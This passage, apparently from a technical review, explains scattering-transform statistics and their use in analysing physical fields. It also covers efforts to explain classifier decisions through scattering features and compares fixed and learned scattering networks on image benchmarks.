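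A convincing synthesis shows that the coefficients are enough to guide the search to similar-looking images, but the set may still contain very different ones. People also judge the synthesis by eye, and Cheng and Ménard point out that telling images apart this way is a different task from inferring the physical parameters behind them, even if the two often go together.

Cheng and colleagues report that earlier models based on scattering coefficients and related wavelet statistics did not reproduce vortices or long thin filaments very well. This fits the tree structure's weakness with sharp features, whose frequencies spread over many bands.

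Their remedy is to add correlations between bands. The product of a fine and a coarse wavelet response normally averages to zero because the two oscillate at different rates. Taking the modulus of the fine response first moves its content to lower frequencies, where it can overlap with the coarse response. The average product can then show, for example, that fine detail tends to sit on the crests of a larger wave. After compression, about 100 numbers can describe many physical fields of 256 × 256 pixels.

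### Different inputs with the same coefficients

The 29 coefficients that remain after averaging over positions and orientations cannot determine the 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image. Most of what they leave out, such as the exact position of every grain, is unimportant for a texture, but some of the differences they miss are physically meaningful.

A photograph and its negative can have identical scattering coefficients, and the same ambiguity occurs in physical fields. Vorticity measures how fast a fluid rotates at each point, with opposite signs for clockwise and anticlockwise rotation. If its mean is zero, a vorticity map has the same coefficients as its negative, in which every eddy rotates the other way. Likewise, once the mean is subtracted, a map of matter with isolated dense clumps would have the same coefficients as one with equally isolated voids of the same shape. The correlations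 that Cheng and colleagues add distinguish these cases, because reversing the field's sign reverses the sign of the coarse response but leaves the modulus of the fine one unchanged.

Averaging over orientations discards more information. A mirror image then has the same coefficients as the original, so the coefficients can't distinguish a left-handed spiral from a right-handed one.

### Sparsity and shape

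Even 29 numbers are hard to take in at a glance, so Cheng and Ménard combine the second-order coefficients into two kinds of ratio:

- sparsity: s₂₁ = ⟨S₂ / S₁⟩, averaged over the orientations of both wavelets
- shape: s₂₂ = ⟨S₂∥ / S₂⊥⟩, averaged over the orientation of the first wavelet.

The two wavelets have the same orientation in S₂∥ and perpendicular orientations in S₂⊥. Both ratios still depend on the wavelets' sizes, so each is a small table of numbers unless one averages over sizes too.

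The first ratio is large when the structures the first wavelet detects are concentrated in a few places. Its one-dimensional version is 2/0.8 = 2.5 for the step in the table above and 0.25/0.8 ≈ 0.31 for the wiggle, whose changes are spread out.

A long straight filament illustrates the second ratio. The first wavelet responds strongly on the filament and weakly to either side, so its response varies across the filament but hardly along it. A second wavelet of the same orientation responds to this variation, which makes S₂∥ large and S₂⊥ small. If the filament curls, it matches the first wavelet's orientation only over short stretches, so the response also varies along the filament and S₂⊥ grows.

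Cheng and Ménard illustrated the names of these ratios by generating textures with the same first-order coefficients and sparsity but with shape values from about 0.5 to 2. Low values gave bubbles and swirls, and high values gave wrinkles and filaments.

Skinner, Lawrence and Callies (2025), in *Characterizing Ocean Flows with the Scattering Transform*, repeated the exercise with a vorticity map from a turbulence simulation. They kept the power spectrum fixed and raised or lowered all the values of one ratio by 25%:

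| Change | Visible effect |
|---|---|
| Sparsity +25% | Filaments disappear and leave isolated vortices |
| Sparsity −25% | Filaments fill the space between vortices |
| Shape +25% | Filaments stand out more |
| Shape −25% | Vortices stand out more and filaments become smoother |

These experiments are better evidence for the names than the formulas alone, because they change the statistic while keeping the power spectrum fixed. They also show that either lowering the sparsity or raising the shape ratio can make more filaments visible, so neither ratio alone measures how many filaments there are.

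### Telling ocean flows apart

Skinner and colleagues then tested whether the ratios separate flows that the power spectrum does not. They ran 20 simulations of each of two kinds of turbulence whose energy falls off with frequency at the same rate. One kind consists mainly of smooth vortices, and the other of vortices joined by sharp filaments. The shape ratio was below 1 for the first and above 1 for the second at nearly all scales. The differences between the two kinds were much larger than the variation among the 20 runs of each, so a single snapshot can be enough to identify the turbulence, as one would hope for an ergodic process.

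A more practical problem is to separate waves from the slower eddies and currents that carry heat and nutrients. Satellites pass too rarely to distinguish the two by their speed. In idealised simulations, both started out as random patterns with similar coefficients. The sparsity ratio at fine scales then rose to about 0.16 for the eddying flow but stayed near 0.12 for the waves. (The values depend on the filters and the pair of scales, so 0.12 is low only compared with other values for the same pair.)

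The last test compared two regions, each about 600 km across, in a realistic simulation of the North Atlantic. Their winter power spectra were similar, but the western region, near the Gulf Stream, had higher sparsity and shape values than the quieter eastern one. At fine scales, the sparsity dropped to about 0.12 and the shape ratio to about 1 in May in the east and in July in the west, when waves dominated. The simulation saved hourly snapshots, so Skinner and colleagues could check this interpretation by filtering out the fast waves and recomputing the coefficients. They add that these ratios still lack a rigorous theory like the one that links the slope of a power spectrum to a type of turbulence.

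### Do the names hold in other fields?

Dust in our galaxy provides an independent test. In *Super-resolving Polarized Dust Emission with Transformer-Based Multi-Tracer Fusion*, Lei, Halal and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to sharpen maps of the dust's polarised light and compared its output with a standard model that adds random fine detail. In two patches of sky with prominent elongated structures, the shape ratio fell in the standard model as the difference in size between the two wavelets grew, but stayed high in the network's maps. This should mean that the network's maps contain longer and thinner filaments.

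Lei and colleagues also measured elongation without wavelets, by outlining all regions above a given brightness and analysing the directions of the outlines. This method also indicated that the network's maps were more filamentary. The name "shape" therefore still fit when the subject changed and when elongation was measured differently, although only in two patches that already had clear filaments.

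The ratio of S₂∥ to S₂⊥ measures the direction in which the strength of a pattern varies, which corresponds to straightness only in fields made of separate lines and blobs. Perfectly regular parallel stripes are straight, but the modulus of their wavelet response is constant, so S₂∥ and S₂⊥ are both zero and the ratio is undefined. If the stripes stay straight but grow stronger and weaker along their length, like short-crested waves on the sea, S₂⊥ is large and the ratio falls below 1. A reader who relied on the ratio's name would then expect swirls. Sparsity has a similar limitation, since Cheng and Ménard note that it depends on the chosen filters.

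### From a coefficient to a physical cause

Even a correct description of a field may not identify its cause. In *FLAMINGO*, Marinichenko, van Daalen and colleagues (2025) studied simulated maps of weak lensing, the slight distortion of distant galaxies' images by the matter in front of them. Cosmologists use such maps to measure how clumpy the universe is. But black holes and exploding stars also smooth out the matter by blowing gas out of galaxies.

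To isolate this effect, Marinichenko and colleagues compared pairs of simulations with identical starting conditions, one with gas and stars and one with dark matter only. They cut each sky map into 3,183 patches of 3.6 × 3.6 degrees and divided the average coefficients of the first simulation by those of the second. They report 45 coefficients per patch, although keeping only wavelet pairs in which the second is larger than the first would give 1 + 8 + 28 = 37.

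The gas lowered the coefficients by up to about 10%, mostly at small and intermediate scales. For one second-order coefficient examined closely, the ratio of its value with gas to its value without gas differed by at most about 0.3% between universes with different cosmological parameters, but by up to 4% between different models of the gas. Cosmologists could therefore use this ratio as a correction. The second-order ratios largely followed the first-order ratio for the same first wavelet. Where the first-order and second-order coefficients fall by the same fraction, S₂/S₁ stays the same, which means the gas has weakened the structures without changing their sparsity.

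A lower coefficient means weaker structure, but it doesn't always show what weakened it. A model in which black holes heat the gas and another in which they drive jets gave nearly the same coefficients except at the smallest scales. When Marinichenko and colleagues added the noise expected in a real survey, the effect of the gas shrank from 2–10% to about 1%.

### Why objects are harder

The interpretations in this section depend on averaging over an image whose statistics are the same everywhere. In a photograph of a cat, the ears and the background have different statistics, and the arrangement of the parts identifies the animal as a cat. Averaging over the whole image mixes all of this together. Cheng and Ménard also argue that physical fields are usually much less complex than photographs of animals or recordings of speech, so a few statistics can capture more of what matters.

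Their examples illustrate the difference. They arranged satellite images of sea temperature by two numbers, average sparsity and average shape. Starting from one image with a large eddy, they found 16 similar images among about 100,000 by looking for nearby values. For galaxies, which are objects, they used 30 coefficients and a program that reduces them to a two-dimensional map. Similar galaxies ended up close together, but the map's axes have no names.

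Radio images of galaxy clusters also show objects. Some clusters contain faint, diffuse emission, often as a halo in the centre or an arc near the edge. Bredberg and Tolley (2026), in *Multi-branch classification of diffuse cluster radio emission*, trained several classifiers to detect it in images of 207 clusters from the LOFAR telescope. With the unprocessed resolution and their preferred way of cropping, the average accuracies were:

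| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Scattering coefficients with a small trained network | 0.62 |
| Convolutional network | 0.67 |
| Two-branch network, images in both branches | 0.64 |
| Two-branch network, images in one branch and scattering coefficients in the other | 0.76 |

With slightly smoothed images, the last of these reached 0.86. The coefficients evidently added information that the trained filters had not learned from so few examples, but they were not enough on their own, possibly because Bredberg and Tolley used wavelets and averaging windows of at most about 4 pixels in images 128 pixels wide. Such coefficients describe fine texture, and the trained part has to detect whether that texture forms a halo. The exact accuracies are uncertain because the test set contained only about 40 clusters and was the same in every run.

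## Can a classifier's decision be traced back through scattering features?

A classifier usually combines many scattering coefficients into one decision. To explain the decision, we have to trace it back to the coefficients that produced it, and then trace those coefficients back to a pattern in the input. Weber tried this on an artificial problem whose right answer is easy to see, and he and Saito later returned to the problem with a better method.

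### Cylinders, bells and funnels

The problem has three classes of signals, each 128 samples long:

- cylinder: (6 + η) · χ(i) + ε(i)
- bell: (6 + η) · χ(i) · (i − a)/(b − a) + ε(i)
- funnel: (6 + η) · χ(i) · (b − i)/(b − a) + ε(i)

Here χ(i) is 1 from sample a to sample b and 0 elsewhere. A cylinder jumps up, stays level and drops. A bell climbs steadily and then drops, while a funnel jumps up and then slopes down. The start a is a random whole number from 16 to 32, and the length b − a is a random whole number from 32 to 96. The random number η changes the height of the whole signal, and ε adds noise to every sample, both with a standard deviation of 1.

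Weber also made a harder version by shifting each signal a random distance and moving whatever fell off one end to the other.

His classifier is a logistic regression on the second-order scattering coefficients S(x). It gives each class k a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

z_k = α_k + β_k · S(x), p_k = exp(z_k) / Σⱼ exp(z_j)

Training fits the offsets α and the weights β. A lasso penalty, proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, makes most of the weights exactly zero. The classifier therefore depends on only a few scattering coefficients, and anyone can look up their paths.

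Weber trained on 100 signals per class and tested on 1,000 per class. These are some of his results, all with the same kind of regression:

| Features | Original signals | Shifted signals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw samples | 94.7% | 47.1% |
| Fourier modulus | 57.1% | 59.2% |
| Scattering, first-derivative wavelet | 99.5% | 55.6% |
| Scattering, Mexican hat wavelet | 99.83% | 71.2% |

The original problem is easy, since even the raw samples give almost 95% accuracy. With shifted signals, the best scattering classifier made 865 errors, including 769 confusions between bells and funnels. It correctly classified only 60% of the bells and funnels that it did not mistake for cylinders.

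Most of this confusion comes from the filters. A funnel is a time-reversed bell, and reversing a signal reverses the order of its scattering coefficients in time, at least for the wavelets in the table. Once random shifts have spread the signals evenly over all positions, each coefficient has the same average for bells as for funnels. A linear score then also has the same average for both classes, but its values may be distributed differently, which could be why the accuracy is 60% and not 50%. The Fourier modulus is the same for a signal and its reversal, so a classifier that uses it can at best recognise every cylinder and guess between bells and funnels, which would give 67% accuracy.

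### Why the largest weights are negative

In the classifier for the original signals, the largest weights were negative. Most of the paths that mattered for the bell had a single negative weight near the front of the signal, and many of the funnel's weights were negative and near the back. Weber concludes that the classifier treats a bell mostly as a signal without a spike at the front and a funnel as one without a spike at the back, so it identifies each class mainly by ruling out the others.

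This can happen in a made-up classifier with just two features. Let F be the strength of a sudden jump near the front and B the strength of a sudden drop near the back. The bell's score is 3 − 3F, the funnel's is 3 − 3B, and the cylinder's is always 0.

| Signal | F | B | Bell score | Funnel score | Cylinder score | Most probable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell | 0 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 | Bell, 95% |
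| Funnel | 2 | 0 | −3 | 3 | 0 | Funnel, 95% |
| Cylinder | 2 | 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | Cylinder, 91% |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 | Bell or funnel, 49% each |

Both weights are negative, yet the classifier gets all three classes right. We could replace the bell's weight of −3 on F with weights of +3 on F for the funnel and the cylinder without changing any probability, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The lasso penalty favours the single −3 because it adds 3 to the penalty, while the two +3s add 6.

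A negative weight is therefore the way to encode a feature that two classes share and the third lacks with the smallest penalty. "Bells have no jump at the front" and "cylinders and funnels have a jump at the front" describe the same classifier, and the penalty determines which one the weights express. Reading the signs as a fact about bells alone would overinterpret them.

### From the weights back to a signal

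To see what the weights mean in the input, Weber searched for the signal that minimises

‖x‖² − β_k · S(x).

This applies his pseudo-inversion to the weights of a whole class instead of a single coefficient. The results were recognisable but rough. The signal for the cylinder class marked two edges, the bell's rose from left to right, and the funnel's was more active towards the front.

Weber then computed the scattering coefficients of these signals and compared them with the weights. The funnel matched best. The cylinder had roughly the right frequencies, but they were spread over too much of the signal. The bell matched only vaguely, since its strongest positive weight was on the path (69.4 Hz, 98.2 Hz), but the fitted signal tended towards the much lower path (20.7 Hz, 17.4 Hz). For the shifted version of the problem, none of the fitted signals had a clear shape.

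Negative weights cause much of the difficulty because scattering coefficients, which are never negative, cannot match them. In the made-up classifier, the bell's only weight is negative, so the all-zero signal minimises Weber's objective. That signal has no jump at the front, but it looks nothing like a bell, and the classifier can't tell whether it is a bell or a funnel.

Weber also applied the method to simulated sonar echoes from objects in which sound travels at either 2,000 or 2,500 metres per second. Physically, the slower material should return a later and lower-pitched response, so the weights can be checked independently. As expected, the most important first-order coefficient for the slower material was at 15.5 Hz and about 220 milliseconds, compared with 16.4 Hz and about 190 milliseconds for the faster material.

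The fitted signals were less reliable. The one for the slower material had roughly the shape of a real echo, but its oscillations never died away. The one for the faster material contained too much high-frequency energy to be informative. Some of the largest coefficients of the slower material's signal were also on paths that the classifier had given no weight. This happened because important weights of opposite sign were on neighbouring paths, and the search could not raise one coefficient without raising the other.

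### Searching for the most probable signal

Saito and Weber replaced the weights in the objective with the classifier's output. For each class k, they look for the signal that minimises

1/p_k(x) + μ‖x‖₁ + ν‖∇x‖₂.

The first term is small when the classifier assigns class k a high probability. The second is the sum of the absolute sample values, which favours signals that are zero in most places. The third measures the differences between neighbouring samples and favours smooth signals. μ and ν set the strength of the two penalties. The optimisation again uses differential evolution because the gradient of the coefficients is so discontinuous.

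Using the probability solves the problem with negative weights. From the formula for p_k,

1/p_k = 1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_k),

where the sum runs over the other classes. A signal can therefore become a more probable bell by becoming a less probable funnel. In the made-up classifier, adding a drop of strength 2 at the back leaves the bell's score unchanged but lowers the funnel's from 3 to −3, which raises the probability of a bell from 49% to 95%. With weak enough penalties, the search would now find a drop at the back and not silence.

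For the real test, Saito and Weber used 14 Mexican hat wavelets in the first layer and 11 in the second, and kept 7 positions for each pair. This gives 7 × 14 × 11 = 1,078 coefficients, more than three times the number of training signals, which was again 300. The classifier was right on about 99% of 3,000 new signals.

The search found much cleaner patterns than Weber's earlier ones. The bell pattern was active around the sudden drop at the end, the funnel pattern around the sudden jump at the start, and the cylinder pattern around both edges. Saito and Weber call these patterns "class-revealing". One would also expect them from the made-up classifier, which can separate all three classes using only the two edges.

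### How the penalties shape the picture

The term 1/p_k is always at least 1. It is 2 when the probability p_k is 50%, 1.01 at 99% and 1.0001 at 99.99%. Once p_k is close to 1, raising it further barely lowers the objective, but reducing the penalties still can. The search therefore tends to find a small, smooth signal that is just sufficient to bring p_k close to 1, and this signal need not be typical of the class.

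The bell's pattern is concentrated at the drop rather than on the long ramp before it. This could mean that the classifier relies little on ramps, but the sparsity penalty alone could have the same effect. The absolute values add up to about 192 in a bell of height 6 that lasts 64 samples, but only to 15 in a burst of five samples with a value of 3, so the search would leave out the ramp unless it made a large difference to the probability. A better test would be to change the ramps of real test signals, keep their edges and see whether the classifier's decision changes. Saito and Weber do not report such a test or the values of μ and ν, and they leave choosing these values automatically to future work.

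Experience with other networks suggests that the choice matters. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes a similar search on image classifiers that penalises the energy of the image. The search tends to produce mostly grey pictures with a few edges and patches of colour, and many of these pictures look unnatural.

Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, compared several versions of the search on one trained network, which detects faults in car engines from recordings of 500 samples. Their own version, much like Saito and Weber's, penalises large values and differences between neighbouring samples. It produced completely different signals from an earlier method, which works on the signal's frequencies and gives results that look periodic. Because the network was the same, the difference came from the search. Schlegel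 and colleagues call the approach "highly parameter-sensitive".

### A class with a missing component

Saito and Weber also tested their method on signals made from three overlapping triangles, h₁, h₂ and h₃. Each triangle has height 6, and their peaks are at samples 43, 64 and 85. The classes are:

- class 1: u·h₁ + (1 − u)·h₂ + noise
- class 2: u·h₁ + (1 − u)·h₃ + noise
- class 3: u·h₂ + (1 − u)·h₃ + noise

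For each signal, u is a random number between 0 and 1. When u is close to 1, signals in classes 1 and 2 both consist almost entirely of h₁, so some errors are unavoidable. The classifier was right on 88.9% of 3,000 new signals.

The pattern for class 1 had most of its energy around the peaks of h₁ and h₂, and the pattern for class 3 around those of h₂ and h₃. The pattern for class 2 stood out because its energy was not concentrated around h₂, the triangle that this class lacks. Saito and Weber suggest that it may sometimes be better to think of "suppressors" than of feature extractors. Weber's negative weights similarly encode that two classes share a feature that another lacks.

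It is less clear why this happened only for class 2, since every class lacks one triangle. Saito and Weber argue that a pattern with peaks at h₁ and h₃ would have been confused with classes 1 and 3. But class 2 is the only class that contains both triangles, so finding them together should be good evidence for it. The offsets and penalties may have contributed. If the offsets already lead the classifier to assign a nearly silent signal to class 2, adding two triangles increases the penalties more than it improves the classification. In one of Weber's classifiers for the raw samples of cylinders, bells and funnels, the offsets alone gave silence a 94% probability of being a bell.

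#### What the 99.99% measures

Saito and Weber write that each of the three triangle patterns gave a "classification rate of 99.99%" and conclude that the patterns essentially capture how the signals were generated. This figure is most likely the probability p_k that the classifier assigned to the pattern, and it isn't comparable to the 88.9% accuracy on the test signals. Each pattern is a single artificial signal, which the classifier gets either right or wrong, so the figure can't be an accuracy on that pattern. It can't be an accuracy on the 3,000 test signals either, because one error would lower that to 99.97%.

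If a pattern was found by maximising the probability of a class, a high probability shows that the search worked, but not that the pattern resembles the class. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran an evolutionary search against a network that recognises handwritten digits. Within 50 generations, the search produced images that looked like static but that the network classified as digits with at least 99.99% confidence.

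Nguyen and colleagues suspect that this happens because a classifier only divides up the space of possible inputs. The region it assigns to a class can be far larger than the part containing real examples, so the search can go deep into that region without coming near any of them. To be assigned to a class, an image also needs only the features that distinguish that class from the others. For example, their "baseball" has red stitching on a white background but is not recognisable as a baseball without the label. The bell that is mostly a sudden drop is similar.

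Saito and Weber's patterns are more convincing than the static because they match the known formulas for the signals. On a real problem, nobody would have those formulas to check the patterns against, and a probability of 99.99% would not be a substitute.

### Does the method need a transparent extractor?

Saito and Weber state that their method should in principle work with any model that outputs class probabilities, including deep networks. Others had already used similar methods on deep networks. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* maximises log p_k(x) − λ‖x‖², which also rewards a high class probability and penalises large inputs. The search is easier with deep networks because it can follow the gradient.

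The patterns for bells and funnels are therefore weak evidence that a transparent extractor makes decisions easier to explain. The search uses only the classifier's output, not the wavelets or paths. Measuring how much the scattering transform contributed would require running the same search, with the same penalties, on an ordinary network trained to solve the same problem. If that search also found the edges, the clarity of the patterns would come from the problem and the penalties.

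Transparency might still help people decide whether to trust the pictures. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that people can manipulate such pictures without changing how a network handles real images. In one experiment, they added units that stay inactive on every training image but respond strongly to the artificial images created by the search. All 512 units in one layer then produced nearly the same picture, and the network's accuracy did not change.

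The same trick could work on a scattering classifier if someone gave a large weight to a coefficient that is zero for all real signals but not for every possible signal. The weight would never affect a real decision, but it could dominate the pattern that the search finds. In a linear classifier it would be easy to detect, since anyone could compare the list of weights with the coefficients of the training data. Honest training with a lasso penalty would also remove the weight, because it increases the penalty without improving the fit.

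Geirhos and colleagues also proved that such pictures are guaranteed to be reliable only if one already knows a lot about the network, and they recommend building networks with more structure. A scattering network has that kind of structure, but knowing its filters isn't enough to prove that the pictures are reliable.

The extractor's transparency helped more directly to explain the errors on shifted signals. The confusion between bells and funnels follows from how the filters treat mirror images, so one could have predicted it before training the classifier. One would have to train a network with learned filters before checking whether it has the same weakness.

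## How much accuracy do fixed features give up, and how much learning restores it?

Fixed features lose little accuracy when images of the same class differ mainly by shifts and small warps, because the scattering transform suppresses these differences, but they lose a great deal on photographs of objects. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers recovered most of the lost accuracy by adding trained parts to the fixed filters.

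### Digits, textures and small training sets

*Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks* (Zarka, Guth and Mallat, 2020) reports error rates for linear classifiers trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifier misread 7.4% of the digits using raw pixels, 1.3% using the output of one trained layer, and 0.8% using scattering coefficients. *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning* (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues, 2019) names textures as another problem on which fixed wavelets do almost as well as trained networks. In both problems, most of the variation within a class comes from shifts and deformations.

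Fixed filters also help when there are few examples. Oyallon and colleagues compared a trained network that receives scattering coefficients with two networks trained from the pixels up. The task was CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 × 32 pixels, in ten classes. The accuracies were:

| Training images | Scattering, then trained network | Wide residual network | VGG network |
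|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38.9% | 34.7% | 25.5% |
| 500 | 54.7% | 46.5% | 46.2% |
| 1,000 | 62.0% | 60.0% | 56% |
| 50,000 | 93.1% | 95.7% | 92.6% |

A network trained on 100 photographs is unlikely to learn that a shifted horse is still a horse, whereas the scattering transform has this invariance to shifts built in. At 1,000 photographs, the two approaches are too close to separate, given standard errors of 1.1 and 1.8 points. With 50,000, the wide residual network can learn the invariance from the data, and using fixed filters slightly lowers accuracy.

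STL-10, a collection of larger photographs, gave a similar result. With 1,000 labelled images, the scattering hybrid reached 76.0% and a fully trained network 70.1%. The best competitor that also learned from 100,000 unlabelled images reached 75.4%. (The radio images of 207 galaxy clusters, where adding scattering coefficients improved a trained classifier, fit the same pattern.)

A theorem by Zhang and colleagues suggests why a good fixed starting point matters most when data are scarce. They consider all networks whose weights lie within distance R of a starting point chosen before seeing the data. Under a stability condition, their bound on the gap between training and test error is proportional to R/√M, where M is the number of training examples. With four times as many examples, the weights can therefore move twice as far for the same bound.

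### The gap on photographs

The usual large test is ImageNet 2012, which has 1.2 million training photographs, 50,000 test photographs and 1,000 classes. Top-1 accuracy is the percentage of photographs for which the classifier's first choice is correct, so random guessing gives 0.1%. The usual baseline in this literature is ResNet-18, an 18-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its own input.

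Zarka, Guth and Mallat measured an error of 27.7% on CIFAR-10 with a linear classifier on fixed scattering coefficients, compared with 8.8% for a 20-layer residual network. On ImageNet, the error was 73.0%, compared with 30.2% for ResNet-18.

These figures describe the classifier as much as the features. All the scattering transforms in the next table average over windows of about 16 pixels:

| What follows the scattering transform | ImageNet top-1 accuracy |
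|---|---|
| Linear classifier (Oyallon and colleagues) | 17.4% |
| Linear classifier (Zarka, Thiry and colleagues) | 26.1% |
| Linear classifier (Zarka, Guth and Mallat) | 27.0% |
| Classifier with two hidden layers | 42.0% |
| Three trained layers at each position, then a similar classifier | 57.0% |

The three linear results differ by almost ten points, probably because the teams normalised and pooled the coefficients differently. The last row reaches 56.9%, matching AlexNet, the trained network that set the standard in 2012. The three extra layers in that row's network recombine the coefficients at each position without using neighbouring positions.

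The coefficients therefore contained much of the information needed to close the accuracy gap, but a linear classifier could not use it. This weakens Cotter and Kingsbury's conjecture that the gap comes mainly from scattering networks responding to the wrong shapes, because later layers can combine ripples and checkerboards into other shapes.

Zarka, Guth and Mallat locate the remaining loss more precisely by proving that a layer with a linear inverse can never make the best linear classifier worse, because a classifier on the layer's output could always begin by undoing the layer. Wavelets followed by rectifiers have such an inverse if every filter is paired with its negative, since ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) = u. But with eight orientations, each of these layers multiplies the amount of data by 8.25, so four layers would produce more than 4,600 numbers per pixel. Scattering networks avoid this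 by dropping long paths and averaging over phases and positions. These fixed rules can discard information the classifier needs, and training might make better choices about what to discard.

### A sparse code in a learned dictionary

The most limited repair leaves the scattering transform alone and learns one dictionary of patterns in its output. Zarka and colleagues first reduce the coefficients at each position to a list β of 256 numbers. They then look for the list α of non-negative numbers that minimises

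½‖Dα − β‖² + λ‖α‖₁.

The columns of D are 2,048 patterns, α gives the amount of each pattern, and ‖α‖₁ is the sum of these amounts. The first term favours an accurate description of β, while the second penalises every pattern used, so the amounts of weakly matching patterns are set to zero.

Twelve unrolled steps of the kind described earlier compute the code. Each step uses the dictionary twice, to rebuild β from the current code and to compare what is left over with the patterns. In the constrained version, both operations use the same matrix D, as the algorithm requires. In the free version, training sets a separate matrix for the comparison. The ImageNet top-1 accuracies were:

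| Input to the classifier | Linear classifier | Classifier with hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Scattering coefficients | 26.1% | 42.0% |
| Sparse code, constrained | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| Sparse code, free | – | 62.8% |

The dictionary has only about half a million entries, yet it nearly doubles the accuracy of the linear classifier. Reducing the coefficients to 256 numbers requires another 3.5 million weights. These contribute little, because replacing them with a standard compression that ignores the labels loses less than two points of top-5 accuracy, the percentage of photographs whose correct class is among the classifier's first five choices.

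Only about 4% of the code's entries are non-zero. Zarka and colleagues rebuilt the 256 numbers from the code and gave them to the classifier with hidden layers, which still reached 56.9% accuracy. The rebuilt numbers differ from β by about half of β's size, so discarding a large part of the input made classification easier. The team interprets the discarded part as clutter that carries little information about the class.

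The free version gains 3.6 points, but its output does not come close to minimising the objective, so it can no longer be interpreted as a sparse code in the dictionary. Zarka and colleagues say they do not understand it mathematically.

Experiments show that the constrained version does compute the code. The convergence theorem doesn't cover the trained network, because it requires the number of active patterns multiplied by the largest overlap between two patterns to be below ½, and in this network the product is about 60. Zarka and colleagues therefore tested convergence experimentally. After 12 steps, the relative squared error was 0.02, compared with 0.23 and 0.45 for two standard algorithms.

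### A trained network on top

Oyallon and colleagues put a 10-layer residual network on top of a scattering transform with an 8-pixel window. It reached 68.7% accuracy on ImageNet, against 68.9% for a ResNet-18 that they trained with the same settings. The hybrid has fewer trained layers but slightly more trained parameters, 12.8 million against 11.7 million. On the full CIFAR-10 dataset, a similar hybrid reached 93.1% and the best network trained end to end reached 96.0%. Oyallon and colleagues point out that they mostly reused training procedures that engineers had spent years tuning for networks that start from pixels.

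The ImageNet result means that small-window scattering keeps nearly everything a residual network of this size can use. Image reconstructions also support this. Oyallon and colleagues recovered photographs well from coefficients with windows of up to 16 pixels, but at 32 pixels the reconstructions began to lose corners and borders.

The hybrid is less useful for explaining how a network recognises objects, because the part we can describe mathematically replaces only the early layers. The ten trained layers above it are as opaque as before.

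The upper layers also don't need true scattering coefficients as input. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Oyallon and colleagues froze the upper layers of a hybrid with 91.4% accuracy, removed the scattering transform and trained five ordinary layers to replace it. Accuracy fell by only about one point. The replacement layers lack the scattering transform's stability guarantees, which is the most important difference here and one that accuracy does not measure.

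### Learning only how to mix channels

Guth, Zarka and Mallat (2021), in *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks*, put the learning between the wavelet layers instead of after them. Each layer of their learned scattering network computes

xⱼ₊₁ = |W Pⱼ xⱼ|.

Here xⱼ is the stack of feature maps entering the layer, and Pⱼ is a channel-mixing matrix, which replaces the numbers at each position with weighted sums of those numbers. W then applies the same fixed Morlet filters in every layer, and the layer takes the modulus of the result. There are no thresholds or offsets inside the network. Training adjusts only the matrices Pⱼ and the final linear classifier.

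The matrices free the network from the tree structure of ordinary scattering, which confines each second wavelet to a single band. For example, a layer can add the moduli of two bands, or subtract one from the other, before filtering again. Training chooses the combinations that best separate the classes. (Whether a person can read the trained matrices is a separate question.)

A second version also passes on the wavelet responses themselves:

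xⱼ₊₁ = [ |W Pⱼ xⱼ| , W Pⱼ xⱼ ].

This skip connection lets the next matrix use the modulus, the original response or both. The original response still contains the phase, and therefore the position. Position can be informative in photographs, where the sky is usually at the top and the subject near the centre.

These are the errors, all with a linear classifier at the end:

| | Fixed scattering | Learned scattering | With skip connection | Residual network |
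|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27.7% | 11.7% | 7.7% | 8.8% |
| ImageNet, top-1 | 73.0% | 35.9% | 30.1% | 30.2% |
| ImageNet, top-5 | 54.1% | 15.2% | 11.0% | 10.9% |

The learned scattering network and the residual network are about equally accurate on ImageNet, where their top-1 errors differ by 0.1 points, or 50 photographs out of 50,000. The scattering network reaches this accuracy with 12 layers, compared with 18 in the residual network.

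#### Why a small shift is nearly a change of phase

Guth and colleagues call the removal of phase by the modulus *phase collapse*, and they justify it with a theorem. Let ψ be a complex filter of size 1 with centre frequency ξ and bandwidth σ, meaning the typical distance of its frequencies from ξ. If x_τ is the image x shifted by τ, then at every position

|x_τ ∗ ψ − exp(−iξ·τ)(x ∗ ψ)| ≤ σ · |τ| · ‖x‖.

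Multiplying by exp(−iξ·τ) changes only the phase, so a shift much smaller than 1/σ has almost the same effect as a phase change.

The proof uses the fact that shifting the image has the same effect as shifting the filter. The shift multiplies the filter's component at each frequency ω by exp(−iω·τ), whereas the theorem uses the single factor exp(−iξ·τ) for all frequencies. The two factors differ by at most |ω − ξ|·|τ|. Combining these differences over all the filter's frequencies gives a bound of σ|τ|, so the error in the response to x is at most σ|τ|‖x‖.

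If the filter is centred on ripples 8 pixels long, the approximation is that each pixel of shift turns the phase by 360/8 = 45 degrees. For a ripple 10 pixels long, each pixel of shift turns it by 36 degrees, so the approximation is off by 9 degrees after one pixel and by 90 degrees after ten, when it is no longer useful. The modulus of the response to this ripple stays the same however far it shifts.

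#### What this does for a linear classifier

Two classes of striped images might have contrast 1 and contrast 2, with stripes that can start anywhere. At a given position, the wavelet response might be 1, i, −1 or −i equally often for the first class, and 2, 2i, −2 or −2i equally often for the second. Both classes average zero, and no linear rule on the responses can separate them. The modulus of the response is always 1 for the first class and 2 for the second.

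Guth and colleagues prove the general version for classes whose images are equally likely at any shift. A linear classifier on the pixels of such images can use only their average colour. Real photographs have this shift property at best roughly and over short distances, which is why the network removes the phase a little at a time and why the skip connection helps.

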